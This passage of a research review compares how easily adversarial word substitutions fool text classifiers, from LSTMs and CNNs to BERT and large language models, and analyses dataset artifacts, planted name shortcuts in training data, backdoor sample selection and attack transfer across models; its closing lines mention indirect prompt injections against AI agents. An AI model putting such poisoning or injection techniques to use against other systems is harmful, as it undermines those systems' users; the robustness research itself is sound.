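| MR | 2.8 (14.3) | 3.1 (14.9) | 11.5 (16.7) |
| IMDB | 0.0 (3.5) | 0.3 (5.1) | 13.6 (6.1) |
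| Yelp | 1.1 (8.3) | 2.1 (10.6) | 6.6 (13.9) |
| AG News | 1.5 (15.2) | 3.8 (18.6) | 12.5 (22.0) |
| Fake news | 15.9 (11.0) | 16.4 (10.1) | 19.3 (11.7) |

BERT was the most robust of the three models, and for several years this table was often cited for that claim. But BERT differs from the other two in architecture, size and pre-training all at once. *BAE* found the same ranking and suggested that it was possibly due to BERT's size and pre-training. On SNLI, BERT had no clear advantage, keeping 4.0% accuracy under attack compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for two older recurrent models.

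The CNN and the LSTM both used 200-dimensional GloVe vectors, so comparing them comes much closer to isolating the effect of the encoder. The CNN was slightly easier to fool on every dataset, and on four of the five the attack changed fewer words than it did against the LSTM. These gaps are much smaller than those Li and colleagues found under universal attack, such as 88% against 30% with GloVe vectors on AG News. Max-pooling seems to make a CNN unusually sensitive to a fixed phrase, while an attacker who can tailor the edits to each text defeats both encoders.

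A newer experiment supports this. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) trained a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM on the same 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. They attacked both models with a greedy search, a genetic search and a particle swarm search, the last two of which improve many edited copies at once. The CNN did better on IMDB, where the three attacks left it with 0.6% to 2.6% accuracy and the LSTM with 0.2% to 1.6%. The LSTM did better on questions from Yahoo! Answers, which have ten topic labels, keeping 6.5% to 12.2% accuracy compared with 4.9% to 7.2% for the CNN.

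The training method mattered far more. Bouri and Saoud added a training penalty on the largest amount by which each input number can change each output number. This limits J, the encoder's sensitivity in the linear score. With the penalty, both IMDB classifiers kept at least 76% accuracy under all three attacks, and their ordinary accuracy rose slightly. The embeddings and architectures were unchanged, so neither had made the original vulnerability unavoidable.

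The size of BERT's advantage also depends on how researchers score an attack. Chen, Ji and Evans, in *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, ran a genetic search on film reviews and counted a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label at least 70% probability. The search succeeded 93.5% of the time against an LSTM and 45.5% against BERT. When they repeated the test with separate data for validating and attacking the models, the rates fell to 36.75% and 27%, though accuracy hardly changed, at 88% to 90%. They suspect that the models in the second test were less confident, which would make the 70% threshold harder to reach. If so, much of the original 48-point gap reflects confidence rather than how easily the label flips.

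### Does a larger model resist better?

BERT is small by current standards. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of size by using Pythia, a series of Transformers that were pre-trained on the same text and differ in little besides size. They fine-tuned versions with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights as classifiers, using 20,000 examples per task, and repeated the classification runs with at least three random seeds. Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text. The tokens are chosen with the gradient, as in the search for universal texts, but separately for each input.

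Larger models were harder to fool on only some tasks. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion weights made the classifier easier to fool. Size made no difference on an artificial task, deciding whether the first of two words is longer. Size had weaker effects in a second model family, Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues think this may be due to its enormous pre-training dataset, but they did not test this by varying the data.

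For all the models, success rates also rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power. Howe and colleagues allowed different amounts for different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank the tasks by vulnerability. Training on attacked examples again had a large effect, lowering success rates on several tasks from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. But models of all sizes that were trained against attacks adding words at the end of a text did not reliably resist attacks adding words at the beginning.

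Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested word replacement on three families of fine-tuned models. T5 has one stack of layers that reads the text and another that writes the answer. OPT and Llama have a single stack, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. Their attack uses gradients to choose the words and replacements. A selection of its success rates, in per cent, with model sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of weights:

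| Dataset | T5, 60M | T5, 3B | OPT, 125M | OPT, 2.7B | Llama, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85 | 64 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| SST-2 | 73 | 84 | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| AG News | 58 | 21 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 60 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 23 |

Larger models were often more robust, but not always. On SST-2, the attack success rate against T5 rose to 94% at 770 million parameters and then fell at larger sizes, and the 13-billion-parameter OPT model was easier to fool than the 2.7-billion-parameter one.

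Yang and colleagues conclude that models with a single stack are more robust than T5. Among models with about 3 billion weights, the single-stack models were much more robust on sentiment, but T5 did as well or better on the two topic datasets. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks, where self-attention on static embeddings failed on sentiment but not on news topics. The model families that Yang and colleagues compared also differ in their pre-training text and method, so architecture may not be the cause even where the gap is large.

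The low rates for OPT may partly reflect a weak attack. The smallest OPT model is about the size of BERT, and TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 85% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues' attack had a 23% success rate against OPT and changed fewer than 4% of the words. Some of its replacements are also poor. In one review, it changed "Waitress messed up 2 orders" to "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders".

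Even the output layer can affect how often an attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues normally had OPT write its answer as a word. When they added an ordinary classification layer, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 23% to 32% for the smallest model but changed by less than 2 percentage points for models with 1.3 billion weights or more.

### Similar networks with different pre-training

Some experiments keep the architecture fixed and change the model's earlier training. Flan-T5 is T5 with extra training on instructions for more than a thousand tasks. Yang and colleagues found that this extra training raised the attack success rate on IMDB from 64% to 75% for the model with 3 billion parameters, but lowered it from 95% to 89% for the one with 220 million. They suggest that the extra training included data similar to IMDB and made the model rely more clearly on particular words.

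*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested models that were fine-tuned on other datasets before being fine-tuned on the target task. For RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, this earlier training raised the average attack success rate on political-bias classification from 35.5% to 47.4%, while accuracy rose slightly. The success rates for BERT-large and GPT-2-large changed by less than 2 points. Two copies of one architecture can differ in vulnerability because of earlier training on unrelated labels, but the effect varies a lot between models.

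The language of the pre-training text matters too, and a multilingual model can resist attacks better than more specialized ones. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five self-attention models on four sets of Bangla texts with three sentiment labels, then trained them on attacked examples and attacked them again. MuRIL, pre-trained on many Indian languages, resisted best, with attack success rates of 40.2% for BAE and 20.6% for TextFooler. BanglishBERT, which belongs to a family built for Bangla, did worst, at 64.2% and 39.6%, and BanglaBERT did almost as badly.

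Ahmed and colleagues credit MuRIL's broader sub-word vocabulary, but they did not vary the vocabulary separately. Unlike BERT, the two Bangla models were pre-trained to detect replaced words in a text, which could plausibly make a network more sensitive to replacements. Each result comes from one random seed, and the researchers used only an automatic similarity score to check the meaning of the edited texts. All five models had already received defensive training, so the figures don't show how vulnerable the models were before it.

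Accuracy on unaltered text is a poor predictor of robustness in such comparisons. Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate models were generally harder to attack. However, *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) tested detectors of fraudulent text messages and found that XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate than a multilingual BERT on unaltered messages but degraded more under heavy character-level edits (degradation scores of 0.23 and 0.15). Both Transformers were much more robust than older statistical classifiers. Character-level edits disguise words instead of replacing them, so the models' sub-word vocabularies may matter more here than under synonym attacks.

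### State-space models

Bouri and Saoud also attacked S4, a predecessor of Mamba, in what they describe as the first robustness study of a state-space model for text classification. S4 used the same GloVe vectors and IMDB reviews as their CNN and LSTM. Without a defence, it was 88.1% accurate on ordinary reviews but did badly under attack. With the sensitivity penalty, its accuracy was 49.4% under the greedy attack and 42.6% under the particle swarm attack, compared with about 76% and 84% for the other two encoders.

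S4 may look like the weakest of the three only because the penalty suits it less well. In S4, the penalty limits how much the current word and the previous state can change a single step's output, but not how those changes build up over a 200-word review. The LSTM has the same problem, but its gates may keep the accumulated change smaller. The experiment included no Transformer trained from scratch, so it can't show how state-space models compare with self-attention without pre-training.

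*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* uses a better-matched pair of models, Mamba and Pythia. Both have 2.8 billion weights, the same maximum text length and the same pre-training data, so only the architecture and its training settings should differ. However, neither model is a fine-tuned classifier, and the attack specifically targets Mamba's state. Fine-tuning both on one labelled dataset and running the same word-replacement search on each would provide the still-missing comparison of the two architectures as classifiers.

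## Word and label statistics in the training data

The experiments with encoders and embeddings left the training data unchanged. But if a word occurs mostly with one label, a classifier of any architecture may learn to associate the two. An attacker could then count how often each word occurs with each label, instead of computing gradients, to find words that cause misclassification.

### How clues get into a dataset

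*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced such associations in SNLI to the way crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses. The workers received an image caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Many took shortcuts, such as contradicting a caption by negating it or by writing that the people in it were sleeping. The instructions may also have influenced them. The example of a true hypothesis for a caption about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of entailment.

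Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Three models that read both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the pairs this classifier got right, but 69% to 73% on the rest.

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove imbalances between words and labels. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) describe a simple model with two labels, in which annotators discard a fraction r of the examples where a word occurs with the "wrong" label. The word then occurs with the other label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples that contain it. If r is 0.2, that is 56% instead of 50%. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, but a larger dataset makes the imbalance easier to detect.

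### Pointwise mutual information

The usual measure of these associations is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ] = log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ]

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words in 133,629 SNLI pairs. "Naked" occurs 248 times in the hypotheses, and 88% of these occurrences are in contradictions. Contradictions make up about a third of all pairs, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "naked" and the contradiction label is log(0.88 / 0.333) = 0.97, using natural logarithms. A PMI of 0 would mean no association. The maximum is log 3 = 1.10, for words that occur only in contradictions.

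A word that occurs only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, also reaches this maximum. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count before computing PMI. The adjusted counts for "naked" are 318 contradictions out of 548 occurrences, which lowers its PMI to 0.55. The number 100 is arbitrary. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), which studies clinical text, adds 50 and leaves out words that occur fewer than five times.

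Gardner and colleagues propose a statistical test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in the class, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. With 28,000 words to test, a strict threshold is a z of about 5. The three measures give these results for contradiction:

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
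|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 1,747 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 45 |
| Nobody | 592 | 93% | 1.03 | 0.78 | 31 |
| naked | 248 | 88% | 0.97 | 0.55 | 18 |
| a word seen once | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

Without a correction, the word seen once ranks first. With either correction it ranks last.

### Single words that fool SNLI models

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by their PMI with each label, adding 100 to the counts, and checked where the words found by their gradient search ranked. All ten words aimed at contradiction were above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" had the highest PMI. Eight of the ten aimed at neutral were above the 98th. The match was weaker for entailment, where "conspicuous" was only at the 22nd percentile, but attacks aimed at entailment mostly failed anyway. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences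 share many words, and inserting a fixed word cannot create that overlap.

They also tried the reverse, putting words with a high PMI for contradiction in front of hypotheses that the premise entailed. One model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". The best word from the gradient search, "championship", cut accuracy to 0.06%, so choosing words by PMI worked almost as well.

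Two of these words, "naked" and "no", might change the correct label. A caption describing two women outdoors does not entail that they are naked, and "no" could be read as a negation. The effect of "tv" is harder to explain this way, and "tv" hurt performance the most of the three.

### Question answering

Wallace and colleagues got a different result on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. They inserted a false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for surrounding words that would make the model select it. SQuAD has no classes, so they computed the PMI between each question type and the words within four positions of the true answers. They then built attacks from the highest-ranked words, keeping the best of 20 random selections. The success rates against one model, in per cent, were:

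| Question type | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With words from the gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 |
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

High-PMI words noticeably helped the attack only for "who" questions. One reason is that PMI ignores word order. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the false answer to "why" questions, the attack's average success rate fell from 31.6% to 1.7%. Some effective words also had no association with true answers. For example, the "why" attack contains "how", which never occurs in the four words before a true answer to a "why" question.

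The training data may still be the cause. When Wallace and colleagues deleted everything in the question except "who", "when" or "where", the attacks succeeded every time. The model apparently selects a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where", and makes little use of the rest of the question. It could have learned this from SQuAD, but PMI between single words and question types would not reveal it.

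### The words found for each encoder

Li and colleagues looked up the words from their universal attacks in the training data. A selection:

| Dataset | Encoder | Word | Occurrences in the target class | PMI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LSTM | appears | 11 of 11 | 3,664 |
| SST-2 | CNN | Lawrence | 11 of 12 | 4,747 |
| SST-2 | Self-attention | pleasurable | 0 of 4 | 17,181 |
| SST-2 | Self-attention | mess | 1 of 30 | 15,939 |
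| AG News | LSTM | quickinfo | 1,813 of 1,813 | 13,250 |
| AG News | LSTM, CNN | hellip | 80 of 80 | 13,187 |
| Yelp | CNN | Slowest | 117 of 117 | 311,557 |
| Yelp | Self-attention | restrain | 8 of 41 | 735,421 |

The attack words for LSTMs and CNNs occur almost only in the target class. "Hellip" is a particularly clear artifact, because it is the web-page code for "…" and has nothing to do with business. The attack words for self-attention rarely occur in the target class. Li and colleagues conclude that self-attention resists artifacts, and suggest this is because it represents each word in the context of all the others.

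Li and colleagues' list has only three words for self-attention, and these may come from failed searches. "Refreshingly", which the search found for a CNN on SST-2, occurs ten times, always in the target class. It would be a strange word to find only in negative reviews, so the list apparently includes attacks aimed at "positive" too. "Mess" seems to come from one of these attacks, but it is an unlikely word for making a review look favourable. They also don't say which embeddings the classifiers used. The most informative words would be those for self-attention with GloVe or fastText, where the attack succeeded on nearly all sentiment texts.

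In a second test, Li and colleagues added each of the five words with the highest PMI on SST-2 to the test reviews. The success rates were 0.1 to 0.2 against the LSTM, 0.1 to 0.5 against the CNN and 0 against the self-attention model. The three-word attacks had reached success rates of 1.00 against CNNs with random or static embeddings, so by this measure artifacts explain only part of the vulnerability.

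### Thousands of words in first place

The ranking is flawed because every word that occurs only in the target class gets the same PMI, whether it occurs once or a thousand times. For such a word, p(class | word) is 1, so the PMI is log(1/p(class)), the highest possible score. "Appears" has this score on SST-2 but ranks 3,664th, so at least 3,663 other words are tied with it. On Yelp, the rank of "Slowest" implies that at least 311,557 words, or 42% of the vocabulary, share first place. Li and colleagues give the formula without smoothing, and most of the tied words are probably very rare.

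The "top five" words are therefore five out of thousands with the same score. If they occurred only once or twice in training, the classifiers probably learned little about them, and the test would underestimate the effect of artifacts. On the other hand, a success rate of 0.1 or 0.2 could consist entirely of ordinary mistakes, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the classifiers erred without an attack. The difference between the CNN and self-attention is better evidence, since both received the same words, but it could also come from a difference in accuracy or training.

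The z-test separates tied words that occur only in the target class, giving scores of 74 for "quickinfo", 15 for "hellip" and 3.3 for "appears". The first two, from AG News, are clearly artifacts, but "appears" falls short of the strict threshold of about 5, as does every other SST-2 word on Li and colleagues' list. The evidence that attacks exploit artifacts is therefore much stronger for news than for short film reviews.

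### Rules for replacing words

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared word statistics with what trained models had learned. They chose six models because attacks on them transferred well, then replaced one word at a time in the training texts with a synonym. For each replacement, they recorded how much the models' average score fell for the correct label and rose for the other labels. They averaged these changes over all the texts containing the word to get rules such as "in a positive review, replace 'average' with 'mediocre'".

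To attack a new text, they applied the highest-scoring rules until they had changed up to 30% of its words. This requires the correct label but no access to the victim model. They also made a second list from PMI alone, scoring the replacement of w by w′ in a text with label z as

[PMI(w, z) − PMI(w′, z)] + Σ [PMI(w′, z′) − PMI(w, z′)]

where the sum runs over the other labels z′. The score is high if the new word is less typical of the correct label and more typical of the others. The success rates, in per cent, were:

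| Victim models | AG News: rules from six models | AG News: rules from PMI | MR: rules from six models | MR: rules from PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | 69.0 | 39.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| LSTM | 75.9 | 45.1 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| CNN | 75.1 | 39.7 | 89.1 | 84.3 |
| BERT | 33.0 | 19.7 | 58.3 | 45.1 |

On AG News, a greedy attack that queried the victim an average of 176 times per text did no better than the rules from six models (69.1%). On MR, it succeeded on 92.0% of texts with 98 queries. Rules made in the same way for SNLI succeeded on 68% to 74% of pairs against three models that were not used to find them, including a large self-attention model. Models trained on the same data therefore share much of the weakness.

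Rules based on word counts alone achieve 90% of the success of the six-model rules on MR, but only 57% on AG News. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' outputs, which reflect both the networks' characteristics and the contexts of the words. But the six models learned from the same data, so their rules can also exploit associations between labels and combinations of words, which PMI misses. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much of the vulnerability architecture causes.

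PMI has the same problem with rare words here. In Yuan and colleagues' examples from MR, many words that apparently occur with only one label share the value 6.478. "Web" has this value for positive reviews and its replacement "network" has it for negative ones, probably because both are rare. A statistic that handles rare words better might narrow the gap.

The PMI rules may also succeed partly for reasons unrelated to PMI. Changing 30% of the words in a short review can cause classification errors even when the replacements are random, and the comparison includes no random replacements. Some rules also change the sentiment; for example, "mediocre" is harsher than "average".

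### Planting an artifact

The studies above look for artifacts in existing data, where many things vary together. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead added artifacts to film reviews. They changed actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2 as a classifier.

After the names were added to 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 75, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the "negative" actor. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" actor. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier mislabelled every test review that contained the misleading actor. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained a planted name and only 80% of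 those had the expected label.

Changing the actor's name does not change a review's assessment of the film, so these errors are clearly due to the training data. They are also evidence against the idea that self-attention protects a classifier from artifacts. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads in the later layers, which attended strongly to the actor's name and pushed the output towards the associated label. When they copied the signals along this path into reviews with a neutral name, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when the reviews contained the "negative" actor's name itself.

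GPT-2 is pre-trained and much larger than Li and colleagues' single attention layer, so both results may hold for the models tested. But Gardner and colleagues found a similar weakness in ALBERT, another pre-trained self-attention model, without planting anything in the training data. They fine-tuned ALBERT on SNLI and then gave it single-word inputs. Words strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly associated words did.

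### Correlation and use

A classifier may not use every association in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested which ones a classifier used. A language model proposed patterns that might indicate the label, and a statistical test kept those that were associated with one. Another language model then rewrote texts to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label, and the researchers measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

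On MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but more pre-training, so pre-training seems to affect which artifacts a classifier uses. One of the strongest patterns was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten, but neither model relied on it.

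In sentiment classification, BERT relied on none of the word patterns tested (five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB). Removing them changed its probabilities by less than 1 percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, call even the link between "amazing" and positive reviews spurious, because the word can also be negated or used sarcastically.

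This result does not show that inserted words are harmless. A rewritten review keeps its sentiment, so the classifier can still use other words after one is removed. An attacker adds a misleading word, which could change BERT's prediction even if BERT can classify ordinary reviews without that word.

### Current language models

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that large language models often relied on shortcuts, mainly in natural language inference, even when they classified text from instructions alone, without being trained on the dataset and its artifacts. It also found that adding a few solved examples to the prompt was not enough to prevent this.

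Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders on damaged inputs, for example with all the nouns removed or the words shuffled. Fine-tuned encoders keep much of their accuracy on such inputs, which suggests that they use clues other than the meaning of the sentences. The language models did the same, except for one that reasons before answering. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that shortcuts in the datasets are responsible, rather than memorisation of the benchmarks, because they found no link between exposure to a benchmark and robustness to damage. Their strongest evidence against memorisation comes from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. However, the experiment measures how little of the input a model needs, and a model could pass or fail it without being easy to fool with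 added words.

Training data written by language models can have stronger artifacts than data written by people. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. In the pairs written by GPT-4, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times, typically in contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI was 88% accurate on GPT-4's pairs, so the artifacts in the two datasets overlap. Attack words found by counting in one dataset might therefore work on classifiers trained on the other, but Proebsting and Poliak did not test attacks.

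## Transfer of edited texts across a pool of 63 models

If classifiers trained on the same data learn the same artifacts, a text edited to fool one of them should often fool the others. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 63 classifiers. They edited texts until one classifier mislabelled them, then gave the edited texts to the rest. Many of the classifiers differ in only one respect, so the results also indicate which differences between two classifiers most reduce transfer.

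### The classifiers and the attacks

Sixty of the 63 classifiers are LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs with one, two or four layers, and CNNs with one, two, four or six. Each of these ten networks comes in six versions. Four versions take whole words as input, with vectors that are initialized randomly or come from GloVe, word2vec or fastText. The fifth takes single characters, and the sixth takes words and characters through ELMo. The other three classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

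Yuan and colleagues trained the whole pool on AG News and again on MR, and attacked each classifier on 1,000 test texts. The two attacks, a greedy one called PWWS and a genetic one, replace words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. For each source model, they randomly drew 500 of the edited texts that fooled it and calculated the transfer rate to each victim model.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the transfer rate, or "fooling rate", as the most popular measure of transferability. It counts a victim model's errors on edited texts even when the model had also mislabelled the originals, so a model that makes many ordinary mistakes will appear more vulnerable to transfer.

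### Subtracting the base transfer rate

Some victims are also easier to fool than others, whatever the source model. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each model twice, with different random initialisations, and measured the victim's base transfer rate, which is how often attacks on one copy fooled the other.

In the paper's example, two victims, A and B, have base transfer rates of 90% and 60%. Attacks made on a third model, C, fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. The difference between source and victim matters less for B, whose rate drops 10 points from its base, than for A, whose rate drops 20, even though C's attacks fool A more often.

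The correction can reverse a ranking in real data too. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, sent news texts to a victim model, trained a source model on its answers, and then put typing errors into the source's most influential words. On AG News the victims mislabelled these shares of the edited texts, in per cent:

| Source | Victim: smaller BERT | Victim: larger BERT |
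|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 47.5 | 42.7 |
| Larger BERT | 37.2 | 59.3 |

Attacks seem to transfer better from the smaller model to the larger one (42.7%) than the other way (37.2%). But the smaller-to-larger rate is 16.6 points below the rate from a source of the victim's own size, while the larger-to-smaller rate is 10.3 points below. This comparison is approximate because these sources were trained on the victim's outputs and are not independent copies of it.

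### Tokenization matters most

Yuan and colleagues then changed one property of the source at a time. For a two-layer LSTM with random word vectors, for example, they measured the effect of architecture with attacks made on a two-layer CNN and a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, also with random word vectors. The average losses compared with the base transfer rate were:

| What differs between source and victim | AG News, greedy | AG News, genetic | MR, greedy | MR, genetic |
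|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.021 |
| Embedding | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Number of layers | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

The order is the same in all four columns. Under the greedy attack, changing the architecture reduces transfer about twice as much as changing the embedding does on AG News, but only slightly more on MR.

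The figure for architecture is probably weak evidence about self-attention. The pool has no self-attention network without pre-training, so no other model differs from BERT in architecture alone. The pool allows a comparison only between recurrent and convolutional networks.

Under the genetic attack, all the losses on AG News are between 0.013 and 0.030, so the ranking matters little in practice. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the contrast. A genetic search picks words partly at random, so it may change more of them than necessary, and a heavily edited text is likely to fool most models. If so, the ranking applies better to attacks that change few words than to attacks in general.

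One of their examples suggests why tokenization matters so much under the greedy attack. They took a news item that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", replaced "Storage" with each of eight synonyms, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct label fell. In each of the twelve one-layer word-level models, "entrepot", "storehouse" and three other rare synonyms all had exactly the same effect. Probably none of these words is in the vocabulary, so the network receives the "unknown" token every time. For a word-level model, replacing "Storage" with "storehouse" would then amount to deleting it, and other word-level models trained on the same news would lose the same clue.

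Character-level and sub-word models still receive the letters of "storehouse", and the five synonyms had different effects on the character-level models. But unknown words can't be the whole explanation, because the loss from tokenization is small for the genetic attack, which uses the same synonyms.

### LSTM to BERT and BERT to LSTM

For each pair of architectures, Yuan and colleagues also averaged the transfer rates over all the models of each kind. These are the rates for AG News under the greedy attack, without subtracting the base rate:

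| Victim | Source: LSTM | Source: bidirectional LSTM | Source: CNN | Source: BERT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.448 | 0.387 | 0.343 | 0.357 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.394 | 0.420 | 0.334 | 0.346 |
| CNN | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.442 | 0.348 |
| BERT group | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.396 |

Each type of model is most vulnerable to attacks generated against models of the same type. The two types of LSTM also share more weaknesses with each other than with CNNs.

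Texts that fool a BERT model also fool an LSTM 35.7% of the time, while texts that fool an LSTM also fool a BERT model 19.0% of the time. Attacks from the BERT group fool LSTMs and CNNs about as often as attacks from the other architectures do, so these averages don't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that attacks made on BERT models transfer slightly worse than others.

The BERT group differs from the rest in tokenization, architecture and pre-training, so the low transfer rates to it can't be attributed to self-attention. The group also has only three models, whereas each LSTM average covers 18.

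Newer experiments on text also show that BERT and its relatives share only some weaknesses. In further tests by He and colleagues, attacks made on the smaller BERT fooled another model with the same architecture 47.5% of the time. They fooled RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained self-attention model, only 27.7% to 36.4% of the time. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) concerns a different attack, in which the attacker uses a source model to choose which training examples to poison. The choices transferred well among BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but an LSTM was generally a worse source for attacking these three.

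Transfer also depends on whether the two models have learned the same labels. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) took attacks made against BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers and tested them on Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier based on a large language model. The transfer rate was 1.8% to 3.1% on one dataset and 8% to 15% on another, and the paper concludes that transfer depends on the dataset, not the architecture. However, it counts a transfer only if the victim model labelled the original text correctly. Llama Guard recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in the first dataset, because its categories do not cover ordinary rudeness, and the low transfer rate there reflects this mismatch. A test with one victim model also can't rule out an effect of architecture.

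### Why transfer is uneven

A common explanation of transfer is that different models have similar boundaries between the labels. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that transfer that is stronger in one direction than the other seems to contradict this, because similarity is the same in both directions.

The linear approximation behind the gradient attacks shows where the difference can come from. Suppose an attack moves the input a small distance ε in the direction of the source's gradient. If g is the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients, then

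change in the victim's loss ≈ ε ‖g‖ cos θ

The angle is the same whichever model is the source, but ‖g‖ is the length of the victim's gradient. A model with small gradients is therefore harder to fool with attacks made on other models, even if attacks made on it transfer well.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that both factors mattered for classifiers of handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. They add a third factor, the complexity of the source model, because the search for an adversarial example on a model with a very irregular loss tends to stop at a peak that other models don't share. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) isolated the effect of gradient length in pairs of small image networks that started from the same random weights. Transfer rates were much closer in the two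 directions when the two gradients had similar lengths, and a curve based on the gradient length of the second model in each pair fitted the rates closely (R² = 0.93).

These experiments used continuous inputs or simple features. The approximation is rough for word replacements because each one is a large step. It can also fail for images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the gradients of large image classifiers were at right angles to each other, yet most untargeted attacks transferred between them.

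BERT is harder to fool directly than the other models. With at most 30% of the words changed, the greedy attack succeeded on 33.2% of AG News texts against BERT, 64.1% against an LSTM and 76.1% against a CNN. But this explains only part of the unevenness in transfer between BERT and LSTMs. Attacks from LSTMs fool the BERT group at a rate 0.206 lower than the group's own attacks do, while attacks from BERT models fool the LSTM group at a rate only 0.091 lower than that group's own attacks. If BERT's general robustness were the only cause, the two drops should be about equal.

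Text selection may account for some of the rest. The experiment measures transfer only on successful attacks, and a successful attack on a robust model usually involves an easy text or very damaging edits. The edited text would probably also fool an LSTM, whereas many edits that fool an LSTM are too weak to fool BERT. This selection effect may be quite strong. At a success rate of 33.2%, 1,000 texts would yield only about 330 successes, so the transfer test must have allowed more edits or used fewer than 500 texts from BERT.

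A similar pattern appears in attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that attacks developed against robust models worked on many other models, while those developed against vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable ones.

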